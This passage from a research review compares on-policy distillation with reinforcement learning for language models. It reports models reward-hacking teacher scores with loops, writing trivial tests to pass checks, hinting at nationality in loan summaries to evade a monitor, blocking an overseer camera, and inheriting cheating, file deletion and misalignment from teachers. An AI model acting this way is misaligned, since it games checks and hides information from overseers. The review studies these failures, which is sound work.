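| Teacher | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
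| Student before training | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

Accuracy rose even though almost no answers ended on their own, so some must have reached the right result and then kept going. The training loss fell as smoothly as in the JustRL run, so the problem was not visible there.

The table implies a minimum for the reverse KL between whole texts. Sorting texts into those that reach the limit and those that don't can't increase the KL, so, assuming the teacher's 2.1% holds at the student's sampling settings, it was at least

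$$0.994\,\log\frac{0.994}{0.021} + 0.006\,\log\frac{0.006}{0.979} \approx 3.8 \text{ nats}$$

A whole-text KL of 3.8 nats isn't low, so the run doesn't strictly contradict the "unhackable" claim. But it averages less than 0.0005 nats per token over 8,160 tokens. A developer watching that average could see almost perfect agreement with the teacher while the student left nearly every answer unfinished.

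The problem was visible before training began. Cui and colleagues averaged the teacher's log-ratios over each of the starting student's answers and sorted the answers into deciles by this average. With the JustRL teacher, answers in higher deciles were more often correct and closer in length to the teacher's own. With the Qwen3-4B teacher, answers in the top deciles were almost never correct, and they were much longer and more repetitive than those in lower deciles. One answer in the top decile consists almost entirely of the fragment "T 10", repeated 2,043 times. Teachers with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters failed in a similar way.

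A high average in these rankings doesn't necessarily mean that the teacher gives the answer more probability than the student does. The average log-ratio at a prefix is minus the reverse KL, so ordinary text from a weak student tends to average well below zero. In a long loop, both models give the next token a probability close to one, so the log-ratio is close to zero and the loop ranks above ordinary text.

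Cui and colleagues tested whether such answers were causing the collapse by giving zero weight to every answer that reached the length limit. The student recovered, and its average score on four competition sets rose 3.08 points, from 10.16% to 13.24%, even though only about 10% of sampled answers still contributed to training. The gain was 0.51 points with the 8-billion-parameter teacher and 2.58 with the 30-billion-parameter one. When training started from a fine-tuned version of the student, there was no collapse and the score reached 16.38%, but that version was stronger to begin with.

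Masking unfinished answers is also a crude check on outcomes, because the student then learns only from rollouts that finish. It doesn't require knowing whether an answer is correct.

### Repetition that the teacher continues

Repetitive output seems to be a recurring problem. Fu and colleagues trace reports of it back to *MiniLLM* in 2023, and they saw it themselves when distilling OpenThinker3-7B into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Once the student fell into a loop, the teacher kept assigning high probability to the repeated tokens. It could also assign high probability to text in which the student kept restarting its reasoning without making progress. OpenThinker3-7B was trained with supervised fine-tuning, so this failure doesn't require a teacher trained by reinforcement learning.

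Yu and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B into Qwen3-1.7B-Base. On a fixed set of prompts, the share of the student's answers containing loops rose from 16.8% before distillation to 48.4% afterwards. One of the student's answers contained "I hope it is correct" 149 times.

They then took the repeating phrase from each such answer and built prefixes that repeated it different numbers of times, measuring both models on the same tokens after each prefix. Sixteen repetitions cut the KL between student and teacher by a factor of 63. The teacher's entropy also fell, so it was assigning a higher probability to the loop continuing.

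In another test, Yu and colleagues cut off looping answers 200 tokens after the repetition began and had the teacher write the next 256 tokens, always choosing its most probable token. The teacher continued the loop in 93% of cases. Always choosing the top token tends to encourage repetition, so a teacher sampling at a normal temperature might leave the loop more often. Still, a student that copied this teacher's most probable tokens at these prefixes would usually stay in the loop.

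Distillation left this student's average accuracy on the nine benchmarks at 6.9%, though pass@8 rose from 21.1% to 25.3%. Its answers grew from 13,465 tokens to 22,395. GRPO with the same student and the same number of rollouts reached an average accuracy of 16.3%, with answers averaging 5,261 tokens. One likely reason is that a check on the final answer gives no reward to a repetitive loop that never reaches an answer, however predictable its tokens are.

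Yu and colleagues also varied which tokens the student learned from. Accuracy was 7.2% when it trained only on the 60% of tokens where the models agreed most, and 14.6% when it trained only on the 20% where they disagreed most. Tokens where the models agree carry little information, as one would expect if many of them come from loops. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) applies this idea by ending a rollout once the reverse KL has stayed low for a while, which improved mathematics results and made rollouts much shorter.

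But answers were still too long when the student learned only from disagreements, averaging 29,655 tokens. Yu and colleagues' full method also limits how negative a score can be, and trains the student toward the teacher's 16 most likely tokens at the positions where the student most underweights them. Accuracy rose to 20.3%, and the average answer shortened to 7,294 tokens.

The last of these changes was enough on its own to reach 18.3%. It teaches tokens the student almost never samples. At positions where the teacher's top choice was missing from the student's top 16, the student's median probability for that token was 0.0002. The same teacher could therefore offer useful guidance at many student-written prefixes, but the sampled log-ratio wasn't conveying it. In related theory, *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) proves that common online algorithms can fail when the student can't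 represent the teacher, and that seeing all of the teacher's probabilities, instead of only the sampled token's, can greatly reduce the number of samples needed.

### Length averaging brings later tokens back in

Wang and colleagues blame many collapses on the way training code averages scores over the tokens in an answer. Suppose a wrong solution of 500 tokens has log-ratios that add up to −100, an average of −0.2. If the student adds 4,500 filler tokens with log-ratios of zero, the average penalty falls to a tenth of its size, −0.02. The student can also improve its average by writing an opening to which the teacher gives high probability, such as a restatement of the problem, and stopping before the difficult reasoning begins. In some of their runs, answers grew toward the length limit, and in another the student eventually wrote only very short ones. Average advantage kept rising in each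 case while accuracy fell.

This explanation is missing a step. The per-token update scores a filler token only by its own log-ratio, so the token gets no credit for diluting the penalties on earlier tokens. A student can learn to dilute penalties this way only if something connects its choice of token to the length of the text.

Averaging within each answer makes that connection. If the program divides every score by the length T of the answer, the effective score of a token is

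$$\rho(a)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{T}\;\middle|\; s, a\right]$$

and T depends on what the student writes afterwards. A penalty is weaker for a token that usually leads to a long answer, and a positive score is stronger for a token that usually leads to a short one.

Suppose at some prefix the student can stop, ramble or take a useful next step. The full answer is 1,000 tokens long if the student stops or takes the useful step, and 8,000 if it rambles. The last two rows show the upward push on each token's logit, with the averaged scores multiplied by 1,000 to make them comparable.

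| | Stop | Ramble | Useful step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student probability | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Teacher probability | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Log-ratio | −0.69 | −0.69 | 1.10 |
| Push without length averaging | −0.143 | −0.143 | 0.287 |
| Push with length averaging | −0.240 | 0.002 | 0.238 |

The student overuses stopping and rambling equally, and the ordinary update reduces both equally. With length averaging, the update reduces only stopping. It is supposed to ignore later tokens, but it now favours rambling because of the later tokens that rambling produces. Length averaging also means that adding a constant to every score changes the average update.

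Cui and colleagues averaged scores within each answer in this way, so the effect could have contributed to the collapse they observed. But it can't be the only cause of such failures. Yu and colleagues averaged over all the tokens in a batch, which gives a token the same weight in short and long answers, and loops still nearly tripled. They also took only one step per batch and used no ratio clipping or penalty toward a reference model, so such failures can occur without multiple steps per batch, clipping or a reference penalty.

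Limiting extreme log-ratios gave modest improvements in Wang and colleagues' experiments. With a 1.7-billion-parameter teacher trained by GRPO, the average over seven benchmarks rose from 28.1% to 28.6% with a hard limit and to 30.4% with a logarithmic one. With the stronger 4-billion-parameter GRPO teacher, it rose from 26.7% to 28.1% with the hard limit and to 26.8% with the logarithmic one. Even the runs without a limit improved the student a lot from its untrained score of 4.5%, so these scores probably come from before any late collapse into very short answers.

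To explain why the stronger teacher did worse, Wang and colleagues compared the average log-ratios of correct and incorrect answers, and found that for this teacher the correct answers had the lower average. They write that its student's accuracy on AIME 2025 stayed near 2% throughout training with a hard limit, but their results table gives 13.5% for what appears to be the same combination. The ranking of the teachers is therefore less certain than the general point, consistent with Cui and colleagues' deciles, that a teacher can be good at solving problems and still score a weaker student's attempts badly.

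### Drift without credit for later tokens

Apart from length averaging, the per-token update has no term that rewards the student for choosing tokens that lead to prefixes where the teacher's probabilities are close to its own. Inside a loop, the two models' probabilities are nearly equal, so the average update is close to zero and makes the loop neither more nor less likely. The increase in loops must come from changes at other prefixes.

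Longer answers could account for much of the repetition. Suppose a student has a 1 in 10,000 chance at each token of starting a loop it never leaves. About 11% of its answers will loop if they would otherwise run to 1,180 tokens, the average length before training in the collapsed run. If training lengthens its answers to 3,000 tokens, like the teacher's, the share rises to 26%, and at 8,000 tokens it is 55%. Only the length of the answers has changed, not the chance of starting a loop at any given token. The teacher can write long answers because it can reach an answer and then stop.

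*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) provides some evidence for this kind of drift. It compares a 0.6-billion-parameter model on identical prefixes before and after 20 steps of distillation, and concludes that the probability of the token that ends its reasoning stayed about the same. Just after a correct answer, for example, the token's log-probability went from −25.9 to −27.2, so its probability was negligible both before and after. If the probability of stopping at any given prefix stays about the same, a change in how often the model stops has to come from a change in which prefixes it reaches.

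Shared parameters are another possible cause. The same weights produce the student's probabilities at every prefix, so training at one prefix can change its behavior at others. For example, learning to copy phrases accurately when restating a problem could make the student more likely to repeat its own sentences later. None of these studies isolates this effect.

A more mundane possible explanation is that the student and teacher may use different special tokens to mark the end of a text. If the student ends its answers with a token that the teacher rarely uses, the log-ratio heavily penalizes it for stopping. Fu and colleagues found that ignoring mismatched special tokens raised their student's average from 36.4% to 40.7%. Such a mismatch could matter when a pretrained-only student learns from a chat model, as in the Qwen3 collapses, but whether it contributed to them is unknown.

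Once loops become common, generating new rollouts after each update can make recovery harder, because the more the student loops, the more loops it trains on. If half of its answers are 8,000-token loops and the other half are ordinary 1,000-token solutions, the loops supply 89% of the tokens. Averaging the loss over all tokens then gives only 11% of the weight to the solutions, where the teacher can still correct the student.

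That kind of feedback would produce a sudden collapse, and *Demystifying OPD* (2026) describes one. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B as the student and either of two 7-billion-parameter teachers, training was stable at first, but then truncation and repetition rose sharply and stayed high. Mixing in other training data and adding a KL penalty prevented the sharp rise. With one teacher, truncation held steady at a moderate level and repetition stayed near zero, while with the other, both rose only slightly near the end.

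### Reward hacking, or imitation where the teacher is a poor guide

Cui and colleagues call the collapse they observed reward hacking. The student's answers got worse as it followed the teacher's scores more closely, and the scores had favoured bad answers from the start. The term fits as a description of what happened. The teacher's own output has almost no loops, so a developer who used the scores to make the student write like the teacher didn't get that result.

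The alternative explanation is that the student was imitating the teacher at prefixes the teacher handles poorly. The teacher's 0% severe repetition rate comes from text it wrote itself. When a prefix already contains a loop, the teacher mostly continues it, and so does a student that copies the teacher. DAgger has the same weakness when the expert can't recover from the learner's mistakes.

Masking unfinished answers should improve training under either explanation, because it removes both the answers that exploit the score and the prefixes where the teacher's feedback is useless. An improvement therefore doesn't help decide between the explanations. The same is true of ending rollouts when the KL stays low.

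A more telling test would be to vary how much credit each token gets for what follows it. If the student could learn to steer toward text where it agrees with the teacher, looping would be an effective way to do so. Suppose the teacher starts a certain loop in one text out of 10,000. Always starting it would add 9.2 nats to the student's KL. Yu and colleagues measured a median KL of 0.0004 nats per token in one such loop, which would add about 3 nats over 8,000 tokens. The total would be roughly 12 nats, compared with 150 nats for a non-looping 3,000-token answer with a gap of 0.05 per token. The full-sequence gradient could therefore favour the loop, even though it is the exact gradient of the reverse KL between whole texts.

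The clearest case of this behaviour is the student that Strauss and colleagues trained with credit for later tokens, which refused nearly every harmless request. Their per-token students didn't do this. Imitation at bad prefixes therefore seems the better explanation of how loops persist under the per-token update. Length averaging is an exception, because it can reward a student for where its text is heading. No one appears to have compared loop rates with and without credit for later tokens while keeping everything else the same.

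A teacher that gives poor guidance on the student's prefixes can be trained on them. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) gives the teacher the beginning of a student's answer, has it write the rest, and rewards it when the final answer is correct. The teacher can abandon a bad line of reasoning instead of continuing it. The student's update still doesn't use outcome rewards, but the student is now trained to match the probabilities of a teacher that was rewarded for recovering from the student's mistakes.

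## What a distillation arm can isolate in a comparison with reinforcement learning

Outcomes can influence a distilled student through its own update or through its teacher's training. Thinking Machines sorted training methods by the source of the text and how dense the feedback is. For a controlled comparison, an experimenter also needs to record whether later events affect a token's score and whether outcome rewards shaped the teacher. In the table below, an "unrewarded" teacher never trained on outcomes.

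| Training arm | Who writes the text | What scores it | Do later events affect a token's score? | Did reward shape the teacher? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reinforcement learning | Student | A check of the final result | Yes | No teacher |
| Per-token reverse KL, reward-trained teacher | Student | Each token's log-ratio | No | Yes |
| Per-token reverse KL, unrewarded teacher | Student | Each token's log-ratio | No | No |
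| Forward KL on student rollouts | Student | The teacher's probabilities at each prefix | No | Depends on the teacher |
| Off-policy distillation | Teacher | The teacher's probabilities at each prefix | No | Depends on the teacher |
| Full-sequence reverse KL | Student | The log-ratios of the token and all later tokens | Yes, through agreement with the teacher | Depends on the teacher |

### Which comparisons are informative

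A difference between two arms is easiest to interpret when their setups differ in only one respect. Running per-token reverse KL once with a reward-trained teacher and once with a teacher trained without reward changes only the teacher. Any difference in the students' behavior then comes from the teachers, and if the teachers are otherwise alike, it comes from the reward.

Comparing students trained with per-token and full-sequence reverse KL against the same teacher tests the effect of crediting each token for its influence on later tokens. Strauss and colleagues ran this comparison and found that only the full-sequence student refused nearly every harmless request. But full-sequence reverse KL credits tokens for later agreement with the teacher, so this comparison can't measure the effect of crediting them for later success.

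Forward KL on the student's text differs from forward KL on the teacher's text only in which model generates the text, and from reverse KL on the student's text only in the divergence. Neither comparison reveals much about reward, but both are useful checks. If changing the divergence alters a behaviour as much as replacing distillation with reinforcement learning does, the experimenter has little reason to attribute the latter effect to the reward.

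Comparing outcome reinforcement learning with distillation from a reward-trained teacher tests whether reward has to act on the student directly. The model trained in the reinforcement-learning arm can serve as the teacher, provided that both arms start from the same checkpoint. If the student then performs worse than the teacher, the gap shows what distillation failed to transfer. If the student matches the teacher, direct reward was unnecessary, though reward may still have been necessary to train the teacher.

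Replacing a reward-trained teacher with one trained without outcome reward removes that reward altogether, but the student also now gets feedback on every token, has one target at each prefix instead of many acceptable solutions, and learns from a teacher with different skills. In off-policy distillation, as in supervised fine-tuning, the student also trains on text it didn't generate.

### A study of goal-directed behaviour

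To test whether outcome rewards make a model more goal-directed, a laboratory needs a measure that doesn't simply rise with skill, because reinforcement learning usually improves skill too. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how far a model uses the capabilities it has. A simple index in this spirit divides the model's actual success rate by the rate expected from its skills. Suppose a task needs two skills, and the model shows each in 90% of separate tests. If it fully used both skills, it should finish about 81% of the tasks. If it finishes 57%, its index is about 0.7.

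The laboratory could add tests like those in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), which change an agent's surroundings in controlled ways and look for information about the goal in the agent's internal activations.

If the starting checkpoint has an index of 0.40, reinforcement learning might raise it to 0.70. The laboratory then distils the trained model into a fresh copy of the starting checkpoint, and the student reaches 0.69. Because the student ended up so close to its teacher, copying explains the result just as well as the hypothesis that on-policy distillation makes models goal-directed without reward. As we saw with the implied reward, a reward-trained teacher's probabilities can already favour tokens that lead to success later.

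A second teacher, trained without reward, can separate copying from the effects of the training itself. The laboratory could make one by fine-tuning the starting checkpoint on human-written solutions until it matches the first teacher's skill. Suppose this teacher scores 0.42 on the goal-directedness index. If its student also ends up near 0.42, the student's goal-directedness tracks the teacher's. If the student reaches 0.60, something about the training itself must have added to whatever the student copied.

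A third teacher would test whether it matters how the teacher acquired the trait. The laboratory could fine-tune this teacher on demonstrations of persistence until its index is 0.70, again without using rewards. If its student also reaches 0.69, copying can transfer goal-directedness that did not come from reward.

The laboratory has to choose the unrewarded teachers' training text carefully, because keeping only correct solutions means checking outcomes, and text from a reward-trained model can carry that model's habits. *Countdown-Code* (2026) fine-tuned models on about 15,600 samples, of which only 1.2% contained reward hacks. These models had resisted learning to hack under reinforcement learning, but the fine-tuning strongly affected what they learned in later reinforcement learning.

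The starting checkpoint matters too. If it has already been through reinforcement learning, the study can measure only the effect of *additional* reward.

A negative result would also need checking, since the student may have learned little from its teacher. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* checks this by taking the 10% of answers the teacher rated highest and the 10% it rated lowest, then testing whether training raised the student's preference for the highest-rated answers. It did in both the successful and the collapsed run, so the collapsed student had learned its teacher's preferences.

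### Do students inherit traits that reward didn't create?

As of October 2026, apparently no published experiment measures agency, goal-directedness or reward-seeking after on-policy distillation. The closest evidence concerns subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a teacher's trait from training material that seems unrelated to that trait.

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this with harmful behaviour. They created the teachers by fine-tuning models on bad answers to one narrow kind of request, such as medical advice, which made the models misbehave more widely. Reward played no part in the teachers' misbehaviour. The students started from the original well-behaved model and trained on harmless prompts. An automated judge counted answers that were coherent but unsafe, untruthful or unhelpful.

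The table gives the percentage of such answers for Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over four teachers. The original model gave 6.7% and the teachers 83.3%.

| Training | Broad prompts | Mathematics prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's text | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation, sampled reverse KL | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Off-policy distillation, forward KL | 71.5 | 31.8 |

On-policy distillation therefore passed on most of the misbehaviour, even though the teacher only scored text the student had written. In a related test, the researchers removed student answers that the judge rated as misaligned before each update, which left 80–85% of the answers. The students became as misaligned as they did without the filter, so the method wasn't just reinforcing bad answers the student already gave occasionally.

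The last column shows that studying conduct with mathematics prompts alone, as many comparisons of distillation with reinforcement learning do, can understate how much transfers. Far less misbehaviour transferred to the student on those prompts, even though each pass through the data used 7,500 of them, compared with 1,200 broad ones. A study of goal-directedness that used only mathematics prompts could likewise miss a trait that would transfer readily on other prompts.

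Askin and colleagues also separated the teacher's effect from the text's, using off-policy distillation of Qwen3-14B. Two misaligned models, a medical tutor and a model that specialized in bad summaries of sports material, each served as the teacher on text written by either model. With the medical tutor as teacher, students misbehaved in 52.8% of tests after training on its own text and 51.7% after training on the summarizer's. With the summarizer as teacher, the rates were 12.8% on the tutor's text and 16.4% on its own. The choice of teacher affected misbehavior much more than who wrote the text.

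The best template for the second teacher in the hypothetical study is an experiment by Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They fine-tuned small language models on synthetic documents that describe a particular animal as the one people love most. They then used these models as teachers, training students with exact reverse KL on the students' own continuations of ordinary text, with a filter that removed mentions of the animal. Each control student had a "placebo teacher", which started from the same base model but trained on synthetic documents that didn't mention animals. Students of the biased teachers developed a stronger preference for the animal than these controls did.

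Tang and colleagues' results also show that matching two teachers on a behavioural test isn't enough. When they moved the statements about the animal from the end of each document to the beginning, the teacher stayed about as biased, but its students acquired much less of the preference. Writing the statements in the first person made the teacher more biased but weakened the transfer. Two teachers with an index of 0.70 could therefore pass on different amounts of goal-directedness for reasons unrelated to reward. The laboratory would need several teachers of each kind, trained on varied material.

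All of these teachers should also come from the student's starting checkpoint. Tang and colleagues trained students on number sequences written by a teacher and compared different teacher-student pairings. Among students that showed a stronger preference than every control, the median increase was 35.3 percentage points when teacher and student came from the same model, and 0.8 points when the two models had different starting weights and had seen their pretraining data in a different order.

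More complex behaviour can also transfer, at least off-policy. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, used a chess task that a model can win only by cheating, for example by overwriting the stored position. They steered a teacher's internal activations so that it tried to cheat in every game, then had it write number sequences. Students trained to match its probabilities on those numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training. When the teacher was unsteered or randomly steered, the students' rate was at most 7.3%.

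*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* reports another off-policy case, in which a student trained on a teacher's recorded actions acquired the teacher's tendency to delete files.

Dubiński and colleagues used cheating at chess as a stand-in for reward-seeking and scheming because those are hard to produce and measure reliably. Cheating to win is closer to goal-directed behavior than liking an animal is, but a student could pick up a habit of editing game files without becoming more goal-directed in general.

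### How outcomes get back into the student's training

Even if the teacher wasn't trained with rewards, the student's training can use outcomes. The most obvious way is to add an outcome reward to the loss, as Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) did in *KDRL*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter teacher, and compared the combined loss with each of its parts alone, using average scores over six benchmarks.

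| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.5 |
| Outcome reward (GRPO) | 54.6 |
| Per-token reverse KL | 56.1 |
| Both, with a fixed weight on distillation | 56.8 |
| Both, with a falling weight on distillation | 57.2 |

The hybrids used the K2 squared loss for distillation. Xu and colleagues had first added each rollout's total log-ratio to its outcome reward, but training collapsed early. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same score, so this design turned the teacher's dense feedback into another score for the whole rollout.

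Length may have been part of the problem. The log-ratios were multiplied by 0.002. If the average log-ratio is −0.05, a 15,000-token rollout gets a penalty of 1.5, so even a correct one scores −0.5, which is lower than the −0.2 for a wrong rollout of 2,000 tokens.

A hybrid can also fail to use both signals. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, give distillation a weight α and the outcome reward a weight 1 − α. Write g for the gradient of the distillation loss, κ for the length of the reward gradient divided by the length of g, and φ for the angle between the two gradients. A small step of size η then changes the distillation loss by about

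$$-\eta\,\|g\|^2\,\bigl[\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\kappa\cos\varphi\bigr]$$

With equal weights and κ = 1,000, the distillation loss rises once cos φ falls below −0.001, when the gradients are only slightly opposed. Jiang and colleagues measured ratios as high as 13,000 and found that teacher and reward pushed in opposite directions at about 40% of token positions. When the ratio was high enough, simple mixing became prone to lasting collapse. Their teacher was a copy of the student that could see the reference answer, so other pairs may have different ratios. But an experimenter can't tell from the loss weights how much each signal contributed.

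Outcomes can affect distillation even without a reward term in the loss. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) describes a method that compares each rollout's total distillation score with its result and discards the rollout if they disagree. Xu and colleagues tried applying distillation only to wrong answers, which gave similar accuracy with shorter responses. In both methods, whether the student learns from a token depends on the result of the whole rollout.

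The rule from Lin and colleagues, which keeps positive log-ratios only in correct answers and negative ones only in wrong answers, shows how this adds credit for later success. The average score of a token a is

$$\begin{cases}\rho(a)\,P(\text{correct}\mid s,a) & \text{if } \rho(a)>0\\[2pt] \rho(a)\,P(\text{wrong}\mid s,a) & \text{if } \rho(a)<0\end{cases}$$

Suppose the student opens with method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time, while the teacher does the reverse. The log-ratios are −0.41 for A and +0.41 for B. If A succeeds 80% of the time and B 20%, the rule shrinks these scores to −0.08 and +0.08. If the success rates are swapped, the scores are −0.32 and +0.32, so the push toward B is four times as strong when B works better. Ordinary per-token distillation would push equally hard in both cases, because the student disagrees with the teacher by the same amount.

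Choosing prompts by success rate has a weaker effect. Xu and colleagues controlled the difficulty of their training prompts. If a developer measures difficulty once and uses the same prompts in every arm, the choice doesn't favour any answer over another, so the arms remain comparable. Selection based on the current rollouts can favour some answers. Xu and colleagues also tested applying distillation only to prompts on which every answer had failed, so a token that led to success could switch off the teacher's feedback for the whole prompt. Lin and colleagues describe another method that discards prompts on which the teacher doesn't score correct rollouts sufficiently above incorrect ones.

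A teacher that can see the reference answer, like the one Jiang and colleagues used, brings outcome information into training even if nobody checks the student's answer, because the teacher's probabilities depend on the right answer. A laboratory that wants a distillation arm without outcome information can't use such a teacher.

### Other differences between the arms

Training settings can produce differences that look like effects of reward. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* found that the learning rate largely determined forgetting. It lists the learning rate and gradient clipping among the factors that earlier comparisons changed along with the signal. Askin and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each method and reported the best run. This gives every method a fair chance, but training may then move the model further in some arms than in others. Reporting the behaviour,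 task score and KL from the starting model at every learning rate would let readers compare students that had changed by similar amounts.

Using the same clipping setting in every arm may not make the comparison fair, because clipping affects only large updates. A sampled log-ratio can produce a few extremely large scores, while an outcome score is bounded, so the same cap can change the distillation arm a great deal and the outcome-reward arm very little.

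The distillation and reinforcement learning arms also need the same penalty for diverging from the starting model. In distillation, this penalty acts as a second teacher. Suppose that after a setback, the teacher persists with probability 0.8 and the starting model with probability 0.5. If the reverse KLs to the two have equal weight, the optimal student persists with probability 0.67. An experimenter might conclude that distillation transfers persistence poorly, when the penalty caused the gap between 0.67 and 0.8.

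Teacher strength is harder to match. A reward-trained teacher will often be better at the task than an unrewarded one, so its student may appear more goal-directed only because it is more capable. Matching the teachers' test scores doesn't solve this, since the strongest teacher Wang and colleagues tested was the least effective.

*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tests this more directly by comparing, at each token, the direction of the distillation gradient with the direction that would most increase the student's chance of success. The two agreed more reliably on incorrect rollouts than on correct ones. If the gradients from a reward-trained teacher and an unrewarded teacher aligned similarly with success on the student's own text, a difference between their students would be easier to attribute to something other than task learning.

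### Short-sighted training with a far-sighted overseer

Reinforcement learning can itself be run with little or no credit for later events, which gives another way to separate reward from foresight. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed this to prevent multi-step reward hacking, where an early action sets up a later one to earn an undeserved reward. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It chooses each action to maximize

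$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is an overseer's judgement of how much the action will help later. Rewards from later steps don't count. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognizes as useful when judging the step.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning. They kept the rewards the same and changed only how far credit reached, which is the same kind of contrast as per-token against full-sequence distillation. Two of their three environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps, each a complete response.

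- In a coding task, the model wrote tests and then a program that had to pass them. The first reward covered whether the tests were valid, but not whether they were thorough. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, which made the program's score high and its real quality poor. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and performance on separate, thorough tests was better.
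- In a loan task, the model rewrote an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided using only the rewritten text. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of its summary, which a monitor didn't catch. The MONA model did about as well as possible without that information.
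- In a grid world, an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw this happen. Agents trained with long horizons learned to block the camera and push in a second box. The fully myopic agent didn't.

Per-token distillation, like MONA, gives an action no credit for later rewards. The teacher's probabilities can still reflect foresight, much as the overseer's approval does in MONA. The full-sequence gradient differs from MONA here because it does credit actions for later rewards.

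In MONA's language tasks, a step is a whole response, so the model can learn to plan within it, whereas a step in per-token distillation is a single token. MONA's scores also let an overseer approve of a plan it would never have thought of, while distillation's log-ratio pulls the student toward the teacher's own probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues point out that MONA can outperform imitation, although it will usually earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning.

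The likeness is weakest when outcomes shape the approval. In a variation of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues computed approval by letting a frozen copy of the model make the decision and scoring the result. The model again learned to hint at nationality, even though its training was still myopic. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its actual consequences.

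A reward-trained teacher fails that condition in a different way. Its probabilities stay fixed during distillation, so the student can't use them to test new tricks against real outcomes, but they may already favor tricks that worked during the teacher's own training. If the loan model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning became a teacher, a student could learn its coded summaries one token at a time without ever receiving a score for a loan decision. It would be useful to compare this student with another copy distilled from the MONA model for the same task, because both teachers trained on the same rewards and only one learned to pass itself hidden information.
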